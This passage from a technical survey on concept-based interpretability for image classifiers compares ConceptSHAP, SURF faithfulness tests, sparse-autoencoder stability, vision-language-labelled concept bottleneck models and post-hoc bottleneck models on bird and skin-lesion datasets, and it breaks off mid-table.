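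A nearly full list of concepts can have a completeness of zero. Suppose a model answers "yes" when an odd number of ten independent concepts are present, each with a probability of one half. Someone who knows whether nine of the concepts are present can only guess the answer.

To divide the completeness score among *m* concepts, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. The ConceptSHAP value of concept *i* is

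*sᵢ* = Σ_S [(*m* − |*S*| − 1)! |*S*|! / *m*!] · [*η*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *η*(*S*)]

where *S* runs over all the sets of concepts that don't include *i*. This is the average gain in completeness from adding concept *i*, over every order in which the concepts could be added. Suppose wheels alone give a completeness of 0.6, lettering alone 0.5, and both together 0.9. Wheels add 0.6 if they come first and 0.4 if they come second, so their value is 0.5. The value for lettering is 0.4, and the two add up to 0.9.

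Yeh and colleagues also search for concepts that maximise completeness. They tested this on artificial pictures containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the answer. Eight people tested each method by trying to identify those five shapes from examples of the discovered concepts. They identified all five with Yeh and colleagues' method, and on average 3.75 with k-means and 3.0 with a version of ACE. The result is encouraging, but real photographs have no known list of correct concepts to compare against.

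### Whether the explanation matches the classifier

A weakness of the completeness score is that the network *g* can perform computation that the explanation doesn't show. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) demonstrated this in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* by building a perfect explanation of a classifier's last layer from the layer's own weights, then replacing its directions and importances with random ones. In one version of the completeness test, the perfect explanation reproduced the classifier's top answer for 9% of images and the random one for 98%.

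They also object to tests that delete a concept and measure how far the class score falls, which the ACE and CRAFT papers both used as evidence. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and can produce activations unlike any the classifier normally computes.

Their alternative, SURF, uses only what the user sees. It multiplies each concept score by the concept's importance for a class and adds up the results:

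*ŷᵢ* = Σₖ *αᵢₖuᵢₖ*

Here *uᵢₖ* is the score of concept *k* for class *i* and *αᵢₖ* is its importance. For the crop with both concepts in the toy example, importances of 3 and 1 rebuild the correct class score of 4, but importances of 1 and 1 give only 2. SURF then compares the rebuilt outputs with the real ones for every class. On its probability scale, an error of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

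Kumar and Ahuja tested seven methods, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that classified photographs of everyday objects and animals. The table shows four of these methods and the random explanation.

| Explanation | Probability error | Top answer reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.20 | 99.2% |
| ICE | 0.63 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.88 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.88 | 6.3% |
| Random directions and importances | 0.88 | 1.3% |

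Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the classifier, but CRAFT usually reproduces the top answer, even though its probability error is as large as that of a random explanation. They explain that CRAFT finds the concepts for each class using only images of that class, so the concepts work badly on images of other classes. SURF also treats importances as weights in a sum, whereas CRAFT's are Sobol indices, which measure shares of variance. CRAFT's concepts can therefore help someone understand why the classifier labels a photograph a police van, as the experiment with huskies and wolves suggests, but they are unsuitable for calculating the classifier's full output.

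The test covers only the last layer. SAEs did best there, but an SAE error of 0.20 still means that about a fifth of the probability is on the wrong classes.

### Choosing the number of concepts

The user has to decide how many concepts to look for. ACE and CRAFT use 25 and ICE uses 10, choices that Kumar and Ahuja consider arbitrary. They suggest increasing the number until faithfulness stops improving. This worked for two methods that represent each concept by several directions instead of one. With CRAFT, ICE and ConceptSHAP, adding concepts barely improved faithfulness or reduced it, and the SAE's results improved at first and then fluctuated. For these methods, the user still has to weigh detail against the number of concepts someone is willing to inspect and name.

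### When two runs disagree

SAE training starts from random numbers, so two runs can produce different concepts. The *Archetypal SAE* study measured this by pairing the directions from two runs as closely as possible and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. On DINOv2, the average was 0.54 for a TopK SAE and about 0.93 for the two NMF variants. Fel and colleagues interpret the 0.54 as meaning, roughly, that half the concepts reappear in the second run and half are new, but it could also mean that most concepts have only an approximate counterpart.

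Their remedy is to build each direction as a weighted average of real activations, allowing small deviations. This raised the similarity to 0.93 with almost no loss in reconstruction. But *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the gain to the starting point, because every run began from the same k-means centres. On DINOv2, the mismatch between runs was 0.07 for an ordinary SAE that started from those centres, 0.24 for the archetypal version and 0.43 for an ordinary SAE with random starts. A fixed starting point makes the result repeatable, but agreement between runs then can't show whether the concepts come from the network or from the starting point.

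Unstable concepts may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found in many models and SAE designs that the directions that recur across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others have little individual effect, and different runs often divide the same small region of activation space in different ways. A user can therefore train several SAEs from different random starts and give most weight to the concepts that recur. Similar directions from different runs may still affect the output differently, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also tests whether removing each one has a similar effect. On DINOv2, a larger share of the pairs passed this test in layer 11 than in layer 6.

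### How well discovered concepts cover human ones

Recurring concepts may still not be the ones a person would choose. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares SAE directions with the directions that a concept bottleneck model learns from concept labels. The "concept cone" of a set of directions contains every sum of those directions with non-negative weights. If the bottleneck model's direction for "hooked beak" lies in the SAE's cone, some mixture of SAE directions can reproduce it. The coverage score measures how much of the bottleneck model's directions sparse mixtures of SAE directions recover.

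On the CUB bird dataset with a ResNet-50 backbone, a trained TopK SAE had a coverage of 0.25, while an untrained one with random weights had 0.65. High coverage is not evidence of meaningful concepts, because random directions can spread widely enough to reach almost anything. Rocchi and colleagues recommend reading coverage together with other measures, such as how well a weighted sum of SAE scores predicts the bottleneck model's concept scores. The trained SAE accounted for 96% of the variation in those scores and the random one accounted for 85%, so much of this predictive accuracy doesn't depend on learned concepts.

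The match between individual concepts was much weaker. For each photograph, the researchers took the 20 most active SAE directions, translated each into its closest bottleneck concept, and compared the result with the 20 most active bottleneck concepts. The F1 score was 0.09 for the trained SAE and 0.06 for the random one. The bottleneck model is an imperfect reference, because its bird concepts may partly encode the species. Even so, the overlap is so small that a user who needs a score for "hooked beak" can't expect one SAE direction to provide it.

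## Concept labels supplied by a vision-language model, alone or with a few expert labels

Some users need a score for a concept such as "hooked beak" and are free to build the model, but have no concept labels. They can use a language model to list the concepts and a vision-language model (VLM) such as CLIP to score how well each one fits each photograph. A concept bottleneck model that uses these scores instead of human labels is called a VLM-CBM. Building one takes a few hours of computing instead of several hundred thousand human judgements, but its concepts can only be as good as the VLM's scores. Users who can get a few hundred photographs labelled by experts have further options.

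### From a class name to a concept score

The three designs that researchers compare most often are LaBo (short for "Language in a Bottle", 2023), label-free CBM and VLG-CBM. All three begin with a language model. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things most commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. For the CUB birds they asked only about features. Five filters then shortened the list:

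1. Drop phrases longer than 30 characters.
2. Drop phrases too similar to a class name, because "a parrot, because it is a parrot" explains nothing.
3. Drop near-duplicates of other phrases.
4. Drop phrases that don't fit any training photograph well, according to CLIP.
5. After training, drop concepts that the model failed to learn.

This left 211 concepts for the birds and 4,505 for ImageNet.

CLIP scores a phrase with two encoders. The image encoder *E_I* turns a photograph *x* into a list of numbers, and the text encoder *E_T* turns a phrase *t* into a list of the same length. CLIP's training pulled the lists for matching pictures and captions together, so the score

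*s(x, t)* = *E_I(x)* · *E_T(t)*

is high when the phrase fits the photograph.

LaBo's algorithm selects a varied set of phrases for each class, and a linear layer predicts the class directly from the phrases' CLIP scores. The user therefore has to use CLIP as the backbone and run it for every prediction.

Label-free CBM works with any backbone. It adds a layer with one unit per concept and trains each unit to imitate CLIP. Let *q* be the unit's outputs for all the training photographs and *p* the CLIP scores for its phrase, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximises

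similarity = (*q*³ · *p*³) / (‖*q*³‖ ‖*p*³‖)

where the cubes apply to each number separately. Cubing turns a score of 3 into 27 and leaves a score of 1 unchanged, so the photographs that fit the phrase best count most. The fifth filter removes concepts whose similarity is below 0.45 on validation photographs. A final linear layer with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class then predicts the answer. This model named 74.3% of the CUB birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network. On ImageNet, the figures were 72.0% and 76.1%.

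*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces the CLIP scores with yes-or-no labels. It gives each photograph, along with the concepts listed for its class, to Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around things described in words. A concept is labelled present if Grounding DINO draws a box for it with enough confidence, and absent otherwise. The method drops concepts that never get such a box. It then trains the concept layer on these labels, with some photographs cropped to a single box.

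| | LaBo | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the VLM supplies | CLIP scores | CLIP scores | Yes-or-no labels and boxes |
| How the model gets its concept scores | Takes them from CLIP | Learns to imitate CLIP | Learns from the labels |
| Backbone | CLIP | Any | Any |
| Final layer | Weights normalised within each class | 25–35 concepts per class | About 5 concepts per class |

The filters miss some odd phrases. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* lists examples from the published bird vocabularies, such as "a Mohs hardness of 10" for label-free CBM and "a loud caw" for VLG-CBM. Grounding DINO must have drawn a high-confidence box for "a loud caw" in at least one photograph, because VLG-CBM would otherwise have removed the phrase.

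VLG-CBM's labels also depend on each image's class. If the language model didn't list "hooked beak" for a species, Grounding DINO isn't prompted to detect one in that species' photographs, and the label is "absent" even when the beak is clearly hooked.

### Limiting the number of concepts

A model with thousands of concepts is hard to read, and its accuracy says little about their quality. Srivastava and colleagues prove that a large enough layer of random directions can support the same answers as the backbone's own activations. They therefore recommend comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts that each class uses:

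NEC = (1/*C*) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[*Wᵢⱼ* ≠ 0]

Here *C* is the number of classes and *Wᵢⱼ* is the weight of concept *j* for class *i*. The bracket is 1 if the weight isn't zero and 0 otherwise. If the only classes are "parrot", which uses three concepts, and "crow", which uses seven, the NEC is 5. Srivastava and colleagues suggest this value because a person can easily inspect five concepts. To reach it, they adjust the penalty on the weights until about five nonzero weights remain per class, then delete the smallest weights to remove any excess.

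The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5. The backbone in the last column is a network already trained to classify the CUB species. LaBo can't use this backbone.

| Concept layer | ImageNet, CLIP backbone | CUB, CLIP backbone | CUB, bird-trained backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 18.0% | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| LaBo | 24.3% | 42.0% | – |
| Label-free CBM | 52.9% | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| VLG-CBM | 59.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |

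A low NEC limits leakage as intended when the backbone is CLIP, and random directions classify poorly. But random directions still classify 69% of the birds correctly when the backbone was trained on birds, which is more than label-free CBM and only seven points below VLG-CBM. That network's activations already separate the species so well that a few arbitrary mixtures of them are enough. A low NEC is therefore weak protection against leakage when the backbone has learned the same classes. Developers can check whether this applies to their own backbone by testing it with random directions.

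The limit also makes short explanations more reliable. Many explanations show only the five concepts that contributed most to an answer, and such a list can omit concepts that decide the answer. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class, the answer changed for 49% of the bird photographs with label-free CBM and 81% with LaBo. With VLG-CBM it changed for 0.1%, as expected for a model that already had about five weights per class.

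### Comparing VLM labels with human ones

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025 and then in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026, tested the three designs on datasets with human concept labels:

- **Shapes3d** contains computer-generated pictures of simple objects, with 42 concepts for colours, sizes and shapes. The task is to say whether the object is a red pill.
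- **CelebA** contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to predict the recorded gender from 39 other attributes, such as hair colour or glasses.
- **CUB** has the familiar 112 bird concepts and 200 species.

All the models received the dataset's own list of concepts, so the test measures the VLM's labels, not the language model's choice of phrases. The table shows precision (the share of the VLM's "present" labels that match the human labels) and recall (the share of human "present" labels that the VLM also gave). LLaVA is a VLM that answers written questions about a picture.

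| VLM | Shapes3d: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | CUB: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Oddly, the VLMs did worst on plain coloured shapes. The researchers suspect that synthetic pictures are too unlike the photographs in the VLMs' training data.

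Class information in the prompts may be another reason for the high figures for birds. The prompt to LLaVA included the species name, and VLG-CBM usually prompts Grounding DINO only with concepts listed for the class. A VLM with this information could get many of CUB's species-wide labels right while using little detail from the image. Class information helps much less on Shapes3d and CelebA, which have only two classes each.

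### Good answers from poor concepts

The study then measured the trained models' concept AUC, which should show how well each model's scores separate photographs with a concept from those without it.

The leakage score extends the check described in the section on knee X-rays and birds. It ranks the *k* concepts by how closely their human labels relate to the answer, weakest first, and trains two simple classifiers on the first *ℓ* of them, one using the model's scores and one using the human labels. The score averages the model's advantage over every *ℓ*:

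leakage = (1 / *kZ*) Σ_ℓ max(*F*_model(*ℓ*) − *F*_human(*ℓ*), 0)

Here *F* is the classifier's F1 score and *Z* scales the result so that its maximum is 1.

Disentanglement measures whether each of the model's concept scores carries information about one human concept or several. If 90% of a score's information is about "bald" and 10% is about "beard", and these are the only two concepts, its disentanglement is 1 minus the entropy of (0.9, 0.1) in bits, or 0.53. The measure ranges from 0, when the information is split equally between the two concepts, to 1, when it is all about one.

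| Dataset | Model | Task F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Ordinary CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | Ordinary CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
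| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CUB | Ordinary CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The main finding is that task accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. On CelebA, all three VLM-CBMs predict gender better than the ordinary CBM, but their concepts are much worse. On the bird dataset, label-free CBM identifies species better than VLG-CBM, although VLG-CBM's concepts match the human ones far better. Three datasets are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but they show that a developer can't judge a model's concepts by its task accuracy.

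The study describes concept AUC as the area under the ROC curve, on which guessing gives 0.5, yet many of its values are far below that. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gives 0.91 instead of 0.79 for VLG-CBM on CUB, and 0.66 instead of 0.25 for LaBo. The earlier study's values look more like areas under a precision-recall curve, where guessing gives about 0.2 on CUB because a fifth of the labels are "present". They are still useful for comparing models within a dataset.

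The low leakage scores on CUB are also weak evidence against leakage. Label-free CBM identifies bird species almost as well as the ordinary CBM, yet its concept scores barely match the concepts they are named after, so those scores must carry other information about the species. The leakage score doesn't detect this because it counts only cases where the model's concept scores predict the species better than the human labels do, and CUB's human labels almost uniquely identify each species.

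### Spreading a few expert labels

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues propose a remedy for users who can pay for a few hundred labelled images. They argue that CLIP may match a photograph badly with the phrase "hooked beak" and still place photographs of similar birds close together. Their model, VH-CBM (for "Vision-plus-Human-guided"), relies on these distances between photographs and takes the meaning of each concept from an expert:

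1. The expert labels the concepts in 340 training photographs.
2. A frozen encoder turns every photograph into an embedding *z*, a list of numbers. The encoder is either CLIP or DINOv3, a vision network trained without text.
3. For each concept, a Gaussian process estimates from the labelled photographs how likely the concept is at any other point in the embedding space.
4. A linear layer learns to predict the answer from these estimates, using all the training photographs.

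A Gaussian process is a statistical method that assumes nearby points have similar values. VH-CBM measures the similarity of photographs *a* and *b* as

*K(a, b)* = *α*² exp(−‖*z_a* − *z_b*‖² / 2*ρ*²)

where training sets *α* and *ρ*. If both are 1, a labelled photograph at a distance of 0.5 has a similarity of 0.88, and one at a distance of 3 has a similarity of 0.01. A new photograph therefore gets its concept scores almost entirely from its close neighbours. If it has none, the estimate falls back towards a default value and its uncertainty is high.

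The table shows F1 scores for CUB and for Derma, a set of about 10,000 images of skin lesions. These scores give equal weight to "present" and "absent", unlike the F1 score in Koh and colleagues' comparison. For a concept found in 20% of images, always answering "absent" gives a score of 0.44.

| Model | Images with human concept labels | Birds: concept F1 | Birds: task F1 | Skin lesions: concept F1 | Skin lesions: task F1 |
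|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | All | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary CBM | 340 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| LaBo | None | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Label-free CBM | None | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| VLG-CBM | None | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 340 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| VH-CBM with DINOv3 | 340 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

On both datasets, 340 expert-labelled images gave better concepts than any VLM-CBM without human labels. The difference is larger on the skin lesions, where all three VLM-CBMs are close to useless. The "concepts" there are seven types of lesion, and the task is to predict whether a lesion is malignant, so an expert who labels the concepts is effectively giving a diagnosis.

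The comparison with the ordinary CBM is less clear because VH-CBM starts from embeddings that large networks learned from huge image collections, while the ordinary CBM learned its features from the task's own images. This difference has a large effect on task scores. With DINOv3, VH-CBM's task F1 for birds was 19 points higher than the fully labelled CBM's, which can't be due to concept labels because VH-CBM had far fewer of them. A fair test would give the fully labelled CBM the same embeddings.

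Comparisons with linear probes on the same embeddings come closer to such a test. On the birds with CLIP, VH-CBM with 340 images came within about three points of a probe trained on all the labels. But with DINOv3, a probe trained on 340 images did at least as well as VH-CBM on the skin lesions and CelebA. A linear probe is worth trying first because it is simpler and may do just as well.

CUB also suits VH-CBM, which copies labels from neighbouring images, because CUB gives every bird of a species the same 112 concept labels. VH-CBM can get all 112 right by finding one labelled bird of the same species, and a random draw of 340 training photographs would include about 165 of the 200 species. Close neighbours would be less helpful on knee X-rays, where the signs vary within a grade.

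The Gaussian process has a clearer advantage in calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives photographs a score of 0.8 for a concept, about 80% of them contain it. VH-CBM's calibration error on CUB was 0.02, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.23 for a linear probe on the CLIP embeddings with the same number of labels and 0.32 for the fully labelled CBM. A volunteer can use reliable probabilities to decide which concepts are worth checking by hand.

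### What 340 images cost

Labelling all 4,800 photographs in the CUB training set for 112 concepts would take 537,600 answers. Labelling 340 photographs takes 38,080, about 7% as many.

In the results above, however, the expert fully labelled only 40 photographs, then answered questions selected by VH-CBM in five rounds. Each round drew 95 photographs at random, which gave 95 × 112 = 10,640 possible questions, and the expert answered the 6,720 whose answers were most uncertain. Each round therefore required as many answers as 60 complete photographs, and the total was 40 × 112 + 5 × 6,720 = 38,080, the same as for 340 complete photographs. But the expert may have to look at up to 40 + 5 × 95 = 515 photographs instead of 340, which takes longer if most of the time goes into opening and studying each image, as it might with X-rays.

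Choosing which questions to ask gave a small and inconsistent gain over fully labelling random photographs. On the birds, it raised concept F1 from 0.81 to 0.82 with CLIP and made no difference with DINOv3. On the skin lesions, it raised F1 from 0.64 to 0.67 with CLIP but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.66 with DINOv3. Fully labelling a random set is simpler and apparently works about as well.

For the birds, labelling each species once would need even fewer answers, at 200 × 112 = 22,400. The reduction in labelling from VH-CBM is more convincing where concepts vary within a class. For the skin lesions, one diagnosis determines all seven concepts, so the expert makes 340 judgements instead of about 7,000.

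### Mixing named and unnamed concepts

Older hybrid models instead kept a small set of labelled concepts and let the network add others. CBM-AUC (2022) trains labelled and discovered concepts side by side. GlanceNets (2022) align some of a generative model's internal factors with labelled concepts, and try to detect inputs that contain unfamiliar concepts to prevent leakage. With a hybrid, a short list of labelled concepts no longer limits accuracy, but someone has to work out what the other concepts mean, and information can leak through them.

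HybridCBM (2025) starts with concepts from a language model and adds learned concepts, which it translates into words. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) used GPT-3.5 to check whether each bird concept was associated with its species. The pass rate was 46% for HybridCBM's concepts and 86% for VLG-CBM's. The test is rough, since a concept can pass even if it is wrong for the photograph, but the result suggests that naming concepts after learning them is still difficult.

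### Testing the concept list with nonsense

Other work from 2026 tries to fix VLM-CBMs directly. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that many of these models compute concepts with one linear layer and the answer with another. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one:

*ŷ* = *W_F*(*W_C f(x)*) = (*W_F W_C*) *f(x)* = *W f(x)*

With enough concepts, *W* can be almost any linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. Linear models that used random strings such as "yeoxs" or terms from Roman law as concepts were still more than 85% accurate on 100 ImageNet classes. So you can't use accuracy to tell a good list of concepts from a bad one. Some linear concept scores can still be meaningful, because a linear layer can recognise hooked beaks correctly.

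Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step before the concept scores. With this step, replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, which makes accuracy more informative about the concepts. But the model with random strings must still have been right more than half the time, compared with 1% for guessing, so the scores for meaningless concepts still carry a lot of information about the class.

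The concept list can also be tested before training. The test takes the 100 concepts that a VLM scores highest for a photograph, converts their scores into proportions *pⱼ* that add up to 1, and computes the entropy −Σ *pⱼ* ln *pⱼ*. The entropy is low when a few concepts match clearly and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 scores are equal.

| Concept list | ImageNet (100 classes) | CUB |
|---|---|---|
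| Relevant concepts | 3.66 | 4.31 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 |

The relevant concept list scores better on both datasets, but on CUB the human-chosen bird attributes score only slightly better than a list of concepts from Roman law. The test can detect a clearly irrelevant list, but it may not be sensitive enough to show which of two plausible lists is better when the classes look similar.

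Tapli and colleagues' last change trains the final layer to imitate an ordinary classifier on the same backbone. This raised accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the ordinary classifier. The concept scores stay fixed during this step, so it can't make them less accurate, but it may help the final layer use information that has already leaked into them. They say this needs further study.

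### Replacing the list with captions

Cagliyan and colleagues use captions instead of a concept list. In their caption bottleneck model, a VLM writes several captions for each photograph, a program removes the names of classes and broader categories, and a text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. To find the concepts, they delete phrases from the captions and measure how much the score for the correct class falls, then group phrases with similar meanings.

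The model correctly classified 76.9% of the CUB birds and 73.9% of the ImageNet photographs, which is competitive with many VLM-CBMs. It did badly on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, scoring 84.2% while most of the others scored between 94% and 99%.

Cagliyan and colleagues call the design "leakage-free" because the classifier receives only words. This input excludes the hidden numerical signals found in soft concept scores, but the words can still be wrong. A VLM that recognises a species may describe its typical plumage even when the photograph doesn't show it. The text classifier is also a large neural network, so a user can read the evidence but can't see how the classifier combines it.

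To test interventions, they added the correct species' top concept to each caption for the 20 bird species with the most mistakes. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. As in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, this edit gives the model a clue to the answer, whether or not the feature is visible.

### Teaching the model where to look

A concept score can also be right for the wrong reason, for example when a model's score for lipstick is based on the cheek. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with outlines of the concepts drawn by people. Its evidence-aligned CBM computes a map for each concept that shows how strongly each part of the image supports it, and averages the map to get the concept score. Training rewards evidence inside the outline and penalises evidence outside it. It also rewards the model when blurring the outlined region lowers the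 score more than blurring another part of the image does.

The researchers compared it with twelve other bottleneck models, all on the same CLIP backbone. In the table, concept precision measures how well the scores rank images with a concept above those without it. The hit rate measures how often a square around the peak of the concept's heat map touches the correct region.

| Model | Source of concept labels | Object parts: concept precision / hit rate | CUB: concept precision / hit rate |
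|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | VLM | 41.5% / 57.6% | 18.2% / 34.3% |
| VLG-CBM | VLM | 81.0% / 56.5% | 19.5% / 22.4% |
| Sequential CBM | People | 84.0% / 55.7% | 28.2% / 56.2% |
| Evidence-aligned CBM | People, with regions | 90.2% / 89.7% | 32.1% / 98.4% |

Because the backbone is the same, these figures are a fairer comparison of VLM and human labels than the VH-CBM results. VLG-CBM's concept precision is within three points of the sequential CBM's on object parts, but almost nine points lower on the birds.

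The hit rate is a lenient measure because the square covers about 16% of the image. The evidence-aligned model also trained on the kind of regions that the test uses. A separate test that removed regions from the images gives stronger evidence. Removing the correct region lowered the concept score by 0.2 to 3.3 standard deviations on average, depending on the dataset, while removing another region lowered it by at most 0.21.

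This model needs people to label the concepts and mark their regions in only some of the training images. With both on just 5% of those images, which for CUB is at most 300, its hit rate was higher than every other model's on all six datasets with marked regions, and its task accuracy was within 1.6 points of the fully labelled version's. Someone with a budget for 300 images could therefore use part of it to mark where each concept is, although concept precision improved with more labels.

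### Keeping some labels for testing

A user who lets a VLM label all the training images still needs some human labels to check whether the VLM's labels are correct. Grounding DINO's precision ranged from 0.18 on Shapes3d to 0.97 on CUB, and task accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

A few hundred random images are enough to check the VLM's labels for common concepts. If a concept is present in 20% of 340 images, the check has 68 examples of it, and the standard error of the VLM's recall is at most about six percentage points. A concept present in 2% has about seven examples, too few to judge, so the user would have to search for more. Labels used for this check should stay out of training, or the result will look better than it is. If the VLM does well on most concepts and badly on a few, the user can drop the weak concepts or pay an expert to label them.

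## Skin lesions: concept labels taken from another dataset

Dermatologists look for particular signs when they judge whether a skin lesion is malignant, such as irregular streaks or a blue-whitish veil, which is a hazy patch over part of the lesion. HAM10000, a public collection of magnified photographs of skin lesions, includes diagnoses but no labels for these signs. Another dataset, Derm7pt, includes those labels. Someone with a classifier trained on HAM10000 can use Derm7pt's concept labels, provided that the classifier represents each sign the same way in both sets of photographs.

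Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, used these two datasets to turn a trained classifier into a bottleneck model. They chose eight concepts from Derm7pt and, for each one, ran 50 images with the concept and 50 without it through the backbone. From these activations they fitted a CAV *vᵢ*, as in TCAV. The score of concept *i* in a new photograph is the projection of its activations onto that direction:

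*sᵢ* = *f(x)* · *vᵢ* / ‖*vᵢ*‖²

If the CAV for the veil is (3, 4) and a photograph's activations are (2, 1), its veil score is (6 + 4) / 25 = 0.4. A new final classifier computes the diagnosis as a weighted sum of the eight scores. It learns its weights from the HAM10000 diagnoses, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero. The backbone and the concept directions stay fixed.

### A new final classifier on an old backbone

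The name "post-hoc CBM" is slightly misleading, because most post-hoc methods leave the whole model unchanged. A post-hoc CBM keeps the backbone but replaces the classifier that turns its activations into an answer. The first question in the selection guide is whether the user can modify the model, and a post-hoc CBM falls between yes and no. A hospital that can't retrain its network may still be able to read the activations and add a new classifier that uses them.

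But the post-hoc CBM is a different classifier, which can disagree with the old one. If the old classifier has to keep making the diagnoses, for example because a regulator approved it, the post-hoc CBM's weights don't explain those diagnoses. TCAV would suit that hospital better.

### What the concepts cost in accuracy

The table shows AUC for the two skin datasets and accuracy for the others. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of everyday things in 10 and 100 classes. Their concepts come from Broden, the collection used by Network Dissection.

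| Dataset | Concepts | Original model | Post-hoc CBM | With residual term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |
| CUB | 112 | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 170 | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 170 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |

On HAM10000, the loss is small but not negligible. An AUC of 0.963 means the original model ranks a malignant lesion below a benign one in 3.7% of pairs, and the post-hoc CBM does so in 5.3%. For the ISIC row, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reused the HAM10000 backbone on another skin dataset. Their figures show that the post-hoc CBM's AUC was 0.085 lower than the original model's there, although they describe it as matching the original on that dataset too.

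"Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models" attributes the drop on CIFAR-100 to concepts too coarse to separate similar classes. Using CLIP's text encoder to compute directions from written descriptions raised the accuracy from 52% to 60%. However, this requires CLIP as the backbone, and the paper considers CLIP less reliable for specialised concepts such as a blue-whitish veil.

The weights for skin lesions look sensible. Veils, irregular streaks and atypical pigment networks count towards malignancy, while regular streaks and typical pigment networks count against it. But if many of Derm7pt's images with veils show melanomas, the "veil" direction may partly capture whether a lesion looks malignant, the same problem as with new vessels and grade 4 eyes. Choosing images with and without a veil from lesions with the same diagnosis would reduce this risk.

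### The residual term

When the concepts are not enough, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second linear classifier *r* that reads the activations directly:

answer score = Σᵢ *wᵢsᵢ* + *b* + *r(f(x))*

They train *r* last, with the concept weights fixed, so that it only makes up for what the concepts miss. In the table, this recovers most of the lost accuracy. But in a later test on environmental sounds, adding the residual term raised the accuracy of a post-hoc CBM with labelled concepts only from 40% to 41%, compared with 67% for the original model.

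The residual term leaves the concept weights unchanged, but they no longer account for the whole prediction. Suppose the concepts give a lesion a score of −0.5, which means benign, and the residual adds 0.8. The total is 0.3, so the model classifies the lesion as malignant even though the concept score alone would make it benign.

On the CIFAR datasets, the residual term mainly changed predictions that the concept part had made with low confidence, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the changes corrected mistakes. This improves accuracy, but doctors are most likely to want a reason in those uncertain cases. A hospital that uses the residual term should show its contribution next to the concepts and flag any lesion where it reverses the diagnosis.

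### Correcting the model by deleting concepts

An intervention in an ordinary CBM corrects one concept score for one image. In a post-hoc CBM, a user can also set a concept's weight to zero for every image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on classifiers with a known bias, for example one whose training photographs of keyboards all included a cat, while the test photographs of keyboards had none.

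Thirty machine-learning practitioners and researchers each edited nine such models. For each model, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and deleted those that seemed irrelevant, taking about 34 seconds. The table shows the average accuracy for the affected class in models without a residual term.

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
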